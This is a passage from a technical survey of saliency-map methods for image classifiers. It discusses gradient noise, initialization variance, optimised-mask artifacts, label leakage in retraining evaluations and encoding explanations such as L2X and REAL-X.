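Random fluctuation would explain scattered specks but not a regular checkerboard. For that, the likely cause is the way a network shrinks its arrays.

In the backward pass that makes a gradient map, a max-pooling layer sends the whole derivative for each block to the position with the largest value. The other positions get nothing, even if their values were almost the same. Suppose a block contains the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. The layer outputs the largest, 0.51. A tiny increase in that value raises the output by the same amount, while a tiny increase in any of the others has no effect, so the four derivatives are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Average-pooling would output the mean, 0.50, and each derivative would be 0.25.

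Convolutions with a stride also produce an uneven pattern. A three-by-three grid of weights that moves two positions at a time covers some positions once, others twice and others four times, so the derivatives at neighbouring positions are sums of different numbers of terms. This unevenness depends only on the layout of the layer, whereas the position that a max-pooling layer selects depends on the image.

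Muzellec and colleagues tested whether these layers were responsible. They measured how much of a gradient consisted of fine detail, using a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves from broad to fine. They compared a trained ResNet50 with an untrained one and with a version that used average-pooling in place of both max-pooling and strided convolutions. In the trained and untrained networks, the amount of fine detail jumped at each step that shrank the array. The amount was much lower in the version with average-pooling.

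The result for the untrained network is more informative because a network with random weights has learned nothing from photographs, so a grid in its gradients can't be a sign of a learned pattern. The ResNet50 comparison with average-pooling can't separate the two causes because it replaced both kinds of layer. Muzellec and colleagues came closer to separating them with VGG16, a simpler network, in which they found a similar rise in fine detail at the max-pooling layers. Reducing the stride of those layers from 2 to 1 lowered the fine detail, but increasing it from 2 to 4 made little difference.

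Average-pooling didn't remove all the fine detail from the ResNet50 gradients. Muzellec and colleagues suggested that the rest might come from strides, which is puzzling if their modified network no longer had strided convolutions. They also found that filtering fine detail out of the gradients improved the insertion and deletion scores of most gradient methods, though it helped less with a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling.

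Replacing the pooling layers shows where the grid comes from, but it also creates a different network whose own derivatives really are smoother. It can't show that the grid misrepresents the original network. Muzellec and colleagues addressed this with another test, based on the fact that a gradient predicts how the output changes after a small change $\epsilon$ to the image:

$$f(x+\epsilon)\approx f(x)+\epsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

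They removed more and more fine detail from the gradient and checked how well it still predicted the new output. The filtered gradients did nearly as well as the original. Gradients that were shuffled, set to zero or replaced with random noise did much worse. They concluded that the fine detail was uninformative and could be treated as noise.

That conclusion depends on which changes one makes to the image. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 5 and −3, and smoothing turns both into 1. If both pixels brighten by 0.01, the score rises by 0.02, exactly as the smoothed gradient predicts. If the first brightens by 0.01 and the second darkens by 0.01, the score rises by 0.08, but the smoothed gradient predicts no change. Fine detail in a gradient matters only for finely detailed changes, such as the tiny alterations in some adversarial examples.

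### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that many new methods relied on explanations of the noise that nobody had rigorously verified. They proposed that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero but lets every positive value through, whether or not it helps to identify the object. If a unit responds to a patch of carpet with a positive value, the network passes that value on, and some of the derivative flows back to the carpet.

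To test this, Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after filling a 10-by-10 square in the upper left corner of every training image with the same random pixels. Because the square was identical in every image, it carried no information about the label, and it barely affected the network's accuracy on test images. The gradient maps were still consistently non-zero on the square across the test images. The researchers concluded that gradient maps can highlight irrelevant features, but noted that this did not mean all noise falls on such features.

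They also tested 100 ordinary images that the network classified correctly. After outlining the objects, they switched off the network's internal responses to either the object or the background, a few at a time and in random order. The correct class lost more of its lead over the runner-up when they switched off the object, so the object mattered more to the decision. But in pictures of the network's internal layers, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. They left counting these features to future work, so this part of the argument relies on visual inspection.

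Small amounts of irrelevant signal can grow as the derivative is multiplied back through the layers to the image. Kim and colleagues found that background values that were relatively small in the later layers became large at the pixels. In a photograph of a cigarette lighter, the gradient map highlighted parts of a plain background. Hiding the faint values in the finished map doesn't help much, because by then some of the noise is as strong as the signal.

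Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, removes the weak values at every layer. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for gradient noise into those that add noise, as SmoothGrad does, and those that change the backward pass through the network. Rectified Gradient belongs to the second group. An ordinary backward pass sends the derivative $R_i$ through unit $i$ whenever its activation $a_i$ is positive. Rectified Gradient sends it through only if

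$$a_i R_i > \tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is a chosen percentile of these products at each layer. An example from Kim and colleagues has four units and the output $a_1+10a_2-100a_3+1000a_4$, plus a constant:

| Unit | Activation | Derivative | Product | Ordinary backward pass | Rectified Gradient, keeping one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | passes | blocked |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | passes | passes |
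| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 | passes | blocked |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | blocked | blocked |

The second unit is kept because it added the most to the output. Choosing by activation alone would have kept the first unit, and choosing by derivative alone would have kept the fourth, which contributed nothing.

As a final step, Rectified Gradient multiplies the result by the pixel values and discards anything negative. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) showed that this multiplication creates an artifact of its own. ImageNet pixel values are usually centred on zero, so the method suppresses pixels near the middle of the colour range, such as those in the paper's example of a great grey owl. Gradient × input can't highlight a black ball for the same reason. The paper proposes leaving out the multiplication.

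Rectified Gradient put little weight on the useless square, and less weight on backgrounds than the other methods did. Kim and colleagues also replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Replacing useful pixels should reduce accuracy, so a lower score means a better ranking. Rectified Gradient scored 0.5385, random removal 0.5562 and the plain gradient map 0.5568. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, the scores were 0.3382, 0.4438 and 0.4455 in the same order, and lower was again better. The gradient map was no better than chance at finding pixels that predict the label, which gives some support to the noise view. However, retraining tests provide weaker evidence about what the original network relied on.

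The parts of an image that Rectified Gradient highlights depend heavily on the threshold. On photographs of a cabbage butterfly, a threshold between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept the butterfly along with flowers or grass, while one above the 95th kept mainly the spots on its wings. With $\tau=0$, the method is equivalent to multiplying the image by the result of Guided Backpropagation, an older technique. Kim and colleagues criticise that technique for partly reconstructing the image regardless of the network's decision, but they argue that higher thresholds avoid this problem. Even so, Rectified Gradient can't show that the network ignored the small contributions it discards. If a network reached its answer by adding up thousands of small contributions, most of them would be missing from the map.

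### Why the derivative may still be right

Supporters of the gradient map can reply that these mechanisms explain why a map looks noisy without making any of its derivatives wrong. Kim and colleagues call a map untruthful if it highlights the square, because the square has no bearing on the label, but the network could still be sensitive to it. Suppose one pixel in the square always has the value 0.7 and a linear classifier gives it a weight of 0.4. The pixel adds 0.28 to every score, and the constant term can cancel this by being 0.28 lower. Because the pixel never changes, removing the weight would not improve the classifier's fit to the training images. Changing the pixel later would still change the score, so the gradient map is correct about sensitivity even though the pixel doesn't help predict the label.

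Much the same is true of the wobbling function, whose derivative at $x=0$ is 11. Raising $x$ to 0.0001 raises $f$ by about 0.0011, as the derivative predicts. Raising $x$ to 0.1 raises $f$ by only 0.095, which is much closer to the 0.1 predicted by the smoothed slope of 1 than to the 1.1 predicted by the derivative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes the same distinction when it describes the plain gradient as being as local as possible and SmoothGrad as slightly less precise about local effects.

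Whether the fluctuation counts as noise therefore depends on how large a change the map's user cares about. Someone who studies the effects of tiny alterations may want the unsmoothed derivative. But most people use a saliency map to find out which parts of a photograph the network relied on, and they would expect the map to hold for changes as large as removing a whole region. A derivative that can go from 11 to −9 when a pixel changes by 0.003 is of little use to them. The reply is correct about what a gradient measures, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a bright speck marks evidence for the network's answer.

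### Maps that change with the random start of training

Parts of a saliency map differ between networks that learned the same task equally well. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a collection of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and other random choices during training, such as the order of the images. All reached between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy.

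For each photograph, they calculated the average map $\mu$ over all the networks and the standard deviation $s$ at each pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert s\rVert_2}$$

The gradient maps had an average ratio of 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was about 70 per cent larger than the part they shared. Measured by squared size, about a quarter of a typical map was common to the networks. The ratio was still well above the value of about 0.18 that 30 unrelated maps would give, because averaging 30 maps doesn't cancel random differences entirely.

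For a photograph of a golf ball, the area that one network's map highlighted had almost no overlap with the area another's did. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand to show how large the differences can get, so the ratios are better evidence of what is typical. They also calculated ratios for several other methods:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
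| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SHAP divides the score among the pixels using a rule from game theory. LIME hides regions of the image and fits a simple linear model to the results. Only Grad-CAM had a ratio above 1, and its maps are coarse, which leaves less room for them to differ.

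SmoothGrad made little difference to the ratio for VGG19 and ResNet18, and the ratio for ResNet101 was lower with it. These were small samples of images, and on CIFAR-10 smoothing raised the ratio in all three networks, in one case from 0.744 to 0.878. The limited benefit isn't surprising, because averaging over noisy copies of an image cancels the fluctuations within one network. If two networks have learned to respond to different things, their smoothed maps will still differ.

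When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, so the starting weights account for some of the variation and other random choices in training account for some of the rest. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio rose when the layers were wider and fell when there were more of them. Adding nonlinear steps such as ReLU or max-pooling lowered it most. The sharp corners of ReLU don't seem to be essential to the variation, because the VGG19 networks in the table used softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and their maps varied about as much as the others.

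Averaging the maps of 30 to 50 networks removes most of this variation. Woerl and colleagues want to use classifiers to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop, and for that purpose anything that depends on the random start is noise. But an average over 50 networks doesn't explain any one of them. If a hospital wants to know why its one classifier gave a particular answer, the quirks of that classifier are part of the explanation.

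The maps could therefore differ because the networks do. Woerl and colleagues say that the variation does not imply that the maps are wrong, and they attribute some of it to networks focusing on different features of the same class, mixed with varying amounts of background noise. Carter and colleagues found that networks did poorly on each other's selected pixels, which also suggests that the networks differ. The ratio alone can't show how much of the variation comes from real differences between the networks and how much is noise in the maps.

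Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, asked a similar question about networks that predict human judgements. They added a small trainable part to each of six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people found AI-generated images. They trained ten versions of each network and compared the maps. They used Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that covers square patches of the image and records the change in the prediction, none of which produces a pixel-level gradient map.

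Maps from the same type of network agreed well. The average correlation between Grad-CAM maps was 0.99 for four of the six types, and 0.78 and 0.85 for the other two. Maps from different types of network agreed much less, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. With patch masking, the average correlation was close to zero for every pair of types except the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

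The high agreement within each type doesn't contradict Woerl and colleagues, who trained every network from scratch. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the pretrained part of each network fixed, so the ten versions differed only in the small added part and in which images they trained on, and they were bound to respond to many of the same features.

In one case, networks with different maps had also learned different things. The VGG networks predicted authenticity about as well as EfficientNetB3, but they did it by tracking image quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of people's quality ratings, the VGG predictions barely correlated with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.20 for EfficientNetB3. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps looked different from those of the other networks, as one would expect if the maps reflected what each network used.

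This doesn't explain why patch-masking maps disagreed among the four networks that did track authenticity. Those networks may have used different parts of the images, but Re Depaolini and Hasson also suggest that scores assigned pixel by pixel, with little smoothing, may have kept the correlations low. One could try to separate these explanations by covering the region that one network's map highlights and showing the result to that network and another. If the maps reflect a real difference, the first network's prediction should change more.

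## The view that optimised masks provoke the answers they claim to explain

Anyone can check an optimised mask by applying it and running the network again, which seems to avoid the problem that derivatives hold only for tiny changes. But a search that can choose any mask may succeed by producing an image that the network handles badly. The mask then shows how to disturb the network, not what the network relied on in the original photograph. Fong and Vedaldi ran into this problem in their own experiments.

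Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a network responds to a certain set of inputs, and they consider it faithful to the extent that its predictions come true. If hiding a swirl of pixels makes a network miss a cup, the rule "hide this swirl and the network will miss the cup" is correct, so they didn't call such masks false. But images with swirls of gray or noise almost never reach a network in normal use, and they wanted to describe the network's behaviour on the images it normally receives.

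### Why an unrestricted search finds ragged masks

The deletion objective has only two terms, a price $\lambda$ for each removed pixel and the probability that the network still gives to the class. Fong and Vedaldi solve it by gradient descent, which changes each mask value a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the total. With $x_i$ for the original pixel, $r_i$ for its infill and $\tilde{x}$ for the masked image, the derivative of the probability with respect to one mask value is

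$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial m_i}=(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}$$

The search hides pixel $i$ a little more whenever this product is larger than $\lambda$. Nothing in the objective connects a pixel to its neighbours, so the mask can become as irregular as the network's derivatives. People who construct adversarial examples often follow the same derivatives. They usually make only tiny changes, in either direction, whereas a mask can move a pixel a long way but only towards the infill.

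An invented linear classifier shows what can go wrong. Its input is a photograph of a plain gray wall with 10,000 pixels, all with the value 0.5. Half the pixels have a weight of 0.01 and the other half −0.01, mixed throughout the image, and the constant term is 3. The weights cancel, so the score is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95 against a rival class whose score is always 0. If the infill is a slightly darker gray, 0.4, replacing every pixel leaves the score unchanged, but replacing only the 5,000 pixels with positive weights lowers the score by 5 and the probability to 0.12. The search would therefore find a speckled mask, and applying it would add a faint speckled pattern to the plain wall. With a lighter infill of 0.6, the same mask would raise the score to 8.

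The cup and pole examples come from a real network, GoogLeNet. The search that produced swirls along the cup's rim used constant colour, noise and blur together. The search that produced sharp marks in the sky and left the pole in view used only a constant colour. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colour and noise were more prone to such artifacts than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts.

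Unfamiliar inputs can mislead even when no one has searched for them. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that separates red and blue points using two features, $x$ and $y$. Training fixes the boundary between the colours where there are data, but elsewhere its position depends on accidents such as the initial weights. Setting $y$ to zero moves the points into the region where the boundary is arbitrary, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. An experimenter would conclude that $y$ was the key feature. Qin and colleagues consider this wrong, because $x$ alone is enough to restore the original points.

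One objection to dismissing ragged masks is that they could be removing real evidence. After Fong and Vedaldi's paper, Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs contain fine patterns that predict the label. There is good reason to distrust the wall's mask, because the wall has no such pattern and the mask's effect reverses with the infill. But if the evidence in a photograph were as faint as a shift of 0.001 in each pixel's brightness, any infill that a person could notice would swamp it. The search would then find much the same speckle whether or not the photograph contained the pattern, so a ragged mask is poor evidence for or against the pattern's presence.

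### Jitter, smoothness and coarse masks

Fong and Vedaldi changed the search in several ways to stop it from exploiting such fine detail. The full objective is

$$\min_m\;\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[P_c(\tilde{x}_\tau)\right]$$

where $\tilde{x}_\tau$ is the masked image after a small random shift $\tau$ of the photograph under the mask.

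This shift, called jitter, is 0 to 3 pixels in their standard setting. A swirl that disturbs the network only when it lines up exactly with the rim of a cup will fail on most of the shifted copies, so the search will tend to discard it. Jitter alone would not help with the gray wall, which looks the same after a shift.

The middle term is the total-variation penalty. It adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power $\beta$, which is normally 3. A row of mask values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has five jumps of size 1, so its penalty is 5. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 hides as many pixels but has only one jump, so its penalty is 1. If the change from 0 to 1 takes four equal steps, the penalty is only about 0.06, so it favours soft edges as well as compact shapes.

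They also search for a coarse mask, which for GoogLeNet has 28 by 28 values, then enlarge it eight times and blur it, so it can't follow individual pixels. A checkerboard on this grid would have 1,512 neighbouring pairs that differ by 1. At the published setting of $\lambda_2=0.01$, the penalty would be about 15, while wiping out the class can improve the objective by at most 1.

These remedies limit the masks that the search can find, and therefore the kinds of evidence it can detect. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their maps failed on very small objects and blamed the penalties. If a network did rely on scattered dots like those Carter and colleagues found, a smooth mask would have to cover whole regions to remove them, and the map would look much tidier than the evidence. The search also starts from the smallest circle in the middle of the picture that removes 99 per cent of the score,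 which may favour objects in the centre. Gupta and colleagues later defended the total-variation penalty on different grounds, as a way to improve soundness.

A smooth mask can still vary with $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty for removing pixels. A follow-up method, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the area of the mask in advance and searches for the most effective mask of that size. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this avoids the sensitivity to $\lambda$.

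Qin and colleagues argue that smoothing, blur and enlargement reduce the problem without solving it, because the original network still has to classify a photograph with pieces missing. In their method, another network fills in a complete image from the selected pixels, and the original network classifies the result. This should keep the original network's inputs closer to normal photographs. But they train the filling-in network alongside the program that selects the pixels, partly to make the original network give the right answer. The filling-in network might therefore add evidence for the class instead of restoring the photograph, which would need checking.

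### The spoon in the chocolate sauce

A surprising highlight that remains after these precautions can still be correct. In a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon, although a person might expect the jar of sauce to matter more. To check, they blurred a rectangular box around each object, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did. They suggested that the training images for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at.

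The check is convincing because a plain box has none of the fine structure that an optimised mask could use to disturb the network. The check used only one photograph, and a blurred rectangle is also an unnatural input, but the blur affected both objects in the same way.

A larger test used 5,000 ImageNet images. The learned masks were blurred again, turned into on-or-off shapes, and applied with blur, noise and a constant colour, although the search had used only blur. The probability of the class fell quickly with all three, which is good evidence that the smoothed masks don't depend on one particular edit. The test didn't include masks made without jitter and smoothing, so it can't show how much those remedies contributed.

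Another experiment gives some support to odd-looking masks, because their strange shapes were a sign of a real alteration to the image. Fong and Vedaldi made adversarial examples and searched for masks that would remove the network's wrong answer. The masks looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on the masks alone could distinguish altered from unaltered photographs with 93.6 per cent accuracy. Applying the masks to 5,000 altered images restored the network's original top answer in 40.64 per cent of them.

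### When the position of the mask reveals the class

Retraining tests such as ROAR make masked images less unfamiliar by training a new network on them. But the new network can learn from the masks themselves. Suppose a method puts a gray block in the top left corner of every cat photograph and in the bottom right corner of every dog photograph. A network trained on these pictures could classify every one correctly from the position of the block, even if the rest of the picture were blank.

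Label leakage requires a new network that has trained on the masks and so could learn, for example, that a block in the top left means "cat". The original network has had no chance to learn this code. It may respond strangely to a photograph with a missing corner, but a mask that provokes it exploits responses it already has. Qin and colleagues call the original network's failure the "artifacts problem" and the new network's failure "encoding prediction in the explanation". They point out that methods which retrain to escape the artifacts problem can run into leakage.

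Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how leakage affects a test score. They used mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. If cats and dogs are equally common, finding out the class is worth 1 bit. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the image after infill. Then

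$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class in the finished image, which largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The terms on the right are the class information that the image adds once the mask is known, the class information in the mask alone, and the class information that the mask adds once the image is known. Rong and colleagues call the last term the mitigator because it offsets the effect of the mask.

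For the gray blocks, the values in bits are as follows. A disguised infill is one that makes the block impossible to find.

| Remaining pixels | Infill | $I(x';C)$ | $I(x';C\mid M)$ | $I(C;M)$ | $I(C;M\mid x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry no information | Plain gray | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Show the animal clearly | Plain gray | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry no information | Disguised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
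| Show the animal clearly | Disguised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A retraining test that fills the removed pixels with plain gray gives the same result whether the remaining pixels are useless or perfect, but with a disguised infill it can distinguish the two cases. This mask fully reveals the class, so the image adds no information to it in any row, even where the animal is clearly visible.

Leakage can make a good map look bad in a retraining test that removes the most important pixels, because it keeps the new network's accuracy high. Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A sensible map marks the object, so the test removes pixels on that side, and the new network gets the answer from where the pixels are missing.

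### How much ordinary maps leak

The blocks are artificial, but Rong and colleagues found heavy leakage with standard methods on CIFAR-10. They made maps with eight methods, turned them into on-or-off masks, and trained a ResNet18 on the masks without any pixel values. Masks from integrated gradients smoothed by SmoothGrad gave almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced by a fixed colour, so the mask is easy to recover from the picture and the mitigator is close to zero.

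This can happen without anyone designing a code. A good map of a horse may trace the horse's outline, and people can recognise a silhouette too. The result strengthens the doubt about Carter and colleagues' retraining experiment with 5 per cent of the pixels, which used the same collection of photographs. They chose those pixels differently, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't apply directly. Training a network on their masks without the colours would measure the leakage.

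Rong and colleagues disguise the gaps by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the four direct neighbours all have the value 0.3 and the four diagonal ones 0.6, the new value is 0.4. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the program solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect filled-in pixels by checking for exact averages.

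The new infill changed which methods did best. The table ranks ordinary integrated gradients and three versions that combine results from noisy copies of the image.

| Pixels removed first | Infill | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | Fixed colour | Ordinary, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-squared, SmoothGrad |
| Least important | Fixed colour | SmoothGrad, ordinary, SmoothGrad-squared, VarGrad |
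| Most important | Neighbour average | SmoothGrad, ordinary, SmoothGrad-squared, VarGrad |
| Least important | Neighbour average | SmoothGrad, ordinary, SmoothGrad-squared, VarGrad |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, SmoothGrad ranked best or worst of the methods depending on which pixels the test removed first. With the new infill, the rank correlation between the two removal orders across all eight methods rose from −0.01 to 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Rong and colleagues suggested that leakage might have caused much of the earlier disagreement.

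It can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation rose almost as much, from 0.01 to 0.58, with the original network, which wasn't retrained and so had no opportunity to learn a code. That rise probably occurred because averages of neighbouring pixels look more like a normal photograph than patches of a single colour do. So the infill seems to reduce both problems, but the improvement in the rankings doesn't show how much each contributed.

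The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues concluded that one could skip retraining, and named their test ROAD. It took about 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 with retraining. The agreement between the tests is some evidence that they work, though both could still be wrong. Rong and colleagues also noted that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since one removal order may reward a method that is good at finding unimportant pixels.

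Qin and colleagues later objected that this remedy doesn't work when very few pixels remain, because there is little to average. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that changing the infill can bias the test, because most methods score pixels relative to a particular baseline. In the four-pixel linear example, removing pixel 1 mattered with a gray infill but not with the lighter one, so a map that is correct for gray may do badly in a test that uses a different infill.

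Cai and colleagues also found a source of misleading scores unrelated to the infill. Pixels on the object can have negative scores if they support some other class more strongly, so a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first leaves these until last. In their example, a photograph of a kite, the pixels left after 90 per cent have been removed still reveal the object, and a retrained network can use them. When they kept the highest-scoring pixels and removed the rest, retrained networks were over 20 per cent more accurate, which suggests that the map had identified useful pixels. When they removed pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, accuracy fell to 6 per cent below that for random removal, as one would expect of a map that finds the relevant pixels.

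### Explanation methods that learn a code

Some methods train one network, the selector, to choose pixels and another, the predictor, to classify the image from those pixels alone. The aim is to explain new images quickly, since the selector needs only a single pass. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this training can fail to produce explanations, because the selector can identify the class from the whole image and encode it in which pixel it selects, and the predictor can learn that code.

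Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A method called L2X, which trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from them, classified the digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel. With ten digits and hundreds of pixel positions, the first network can assign each digit its own position, and the second can identify the digit from that position. The researchers also proved that when the number of selected pixels is penalised, such a pair of networks does best by keeping at most one, provided that the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

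To detect the code, they trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. Random masks say nothing about the class, so EVAL-X can't learn to read a mask. They then used it to classify the digits from the pixels that each method had chosen:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
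| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance. REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues proposed, trains its predictor on random masks from the start, so the selector gains nothing by sending signals. The size of the gaps may be somewhat unreliable, because random masks leave about half the pixels visible and EVAL-X will rarely have been trained on images with only a few visible. Qin and colleagues argue that it is hard to train a network well on random masks when there are many pixels, and that REAL-X finds the pixels that matter to its own predictor, which may differ from those that matter to another classifier.

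A code can be subtler than this. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it without reference to any particular training method. Let $v$ be the set of pixels that an explanation shows, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the method chooses that set. The explanation is encoding if, for some set of cases with a probability above zero,

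$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

This means that the method's choice of which pixels to show gives information about the label $y$ beyond what the pixels' values give. For example, the colour of a background pixel may leave "cat" and "dog" equally likely, while the method's choice of that pixel reveals which label is correct.

Puli and colleagues use an example with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and when $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ with the same probability. An explanation that may show only one coin shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. It always shows the relevant coin, but it is still encoding, because the choice of coin reveals the value of $c$. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label correctly with probability 0.7, and learning that the method selected $a$ raises this to 0.9. The explanation never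 shows $c$, so a reader would not learn from it that $c$ matters.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this kind of hidden information "feature leakage", meaning what the selection reveals about inputs that the explanation doesn't show, such as $c$. It uses "label leakage" only for what the selection reveals about the label. According to the paper, no existing method for choosing inputs case by case could guarantee selections free of such leakage.

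ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score, because the coins left after removing the chosen one are useless for predicting the label. EVAL-X is better in principle, because no encoding explanation can reach its highest score. But if the explanation may show only one coin, EVAL-X still gives a higher score to the one that switches between $a$ and $b$ than to one that always shows $c$ (average log-probabilities of the correct label of −0.44 and −0.69). Puli and colleagues therefore developed STRIPE-X, which accounts for how much the selection reveals beyond the shown values, and proved that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

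That guarantee has the odd consequence that STRIPE-X must rank an explanation that always shows the same corner pixel above the one that shows the relevant coin each time. The corner-pixel explanation is non-encoding because the choice of pixel never varies and so can't signal anything. Avoiding hidden codes is worthwhile, but an explanation also has to be informative.

### Maps made for a chosen class

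Leakage can also occur when no network has trained on a particular method's masks. Most saliency methods, including the gradient map, compute a map for one class that the user picks. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) showed in *Don't be fooled* that if the user picks the true label, part of an image can appear to predict that label better than the whole image does.

Suppose a photograph contains one clue for "cat" and an equally strong clue for "dog", so the two classes are equally likely given the whole picture. Either clue alone would make its class 80 per cent likely, and a map for either class ranks that class's clue highest. If someone always asks for the map of the true label and keeps only the top-ranked clue, the true label will seem 80 per cent likely in every such photograph, but the extra certainty comes from the person who supplied the label.

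Jethani and colleagues count something as leakage only if the selected part predicts the label better than the full input. A map computed from the image alone can't do this on average, because everything in it was already in the image. The one-pixel code for digits hides a prediction in the mask, but it doesn't count as leakage because its accuracy was 96.0 per cent, below the 97.8 per cent reached by a network with access to all the pixels.

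In practice, people rarely know the true label, so they ask for a map of the network's predicted class instead. Because the network computes its prediction from the image, the average can't exceed the average for the full image, but a map of a single image can still exaggerate the evidence for the prediction. Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger of selective highlighting with a hospital note in which a patient "denies chest pain". Leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55 to 80 per cent.

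They tested seven class-specific methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital notes, again judging the selected parts with a network trained on random masks. When they asked for maps of the true label, many of the methods selected parts that made that label look more likely than the full input did. Error in the judging network could explain some of this, but the parts selected by methods that didn't use the label beat the full input only slightly, so leakage was probably the main cause.

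The methods they recommend for this purpose choose features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to those for the full input. For the photograph with two clues, such a method would tend to show both. When every method had to work without the true label, the advantage of these methods was small. One of them scored highest on the heart recordings, with −0.068 against −0.069 for Grad-CAM, and another did best on the retinal photographs, but LIME and a version of SHAP did best on the hospital notes.

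Jethani and colleagues still see a use for class-specific maps when the question is about one fixed class, such as which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing. For a single prediction, they advise looking at the maps for the other classes too, though they concede this may be an unrealistic amount of work.

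## Judging maps without human judgement: completeness and soundness

Smoothing makes a mask look more sensible to people, but that is no reason to think it describes the network better. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues looked for a justification for smoothing that doesn't depend on human judgement. They used only intrinsic evaluations, in which an evaluator masks images, runs the network and compares the probabilities. They argued that "artifact" has no interpretation in this framework, so an evaluator can't penalize a map for speckle or swirls.

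They also thought the usual test of this kind covers only half of what it should. If a network still answers "ship" when given only the pixels that a map ranks highest, most researchers conclude that those pixels caused the answer. But the same method may be able to pick out other pixels in the photograph that make the network answer "cat". Finding pixels that support the network's answer is weak evidence that they caused it if the method can find pixels to support any answer.

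### A map as a proof

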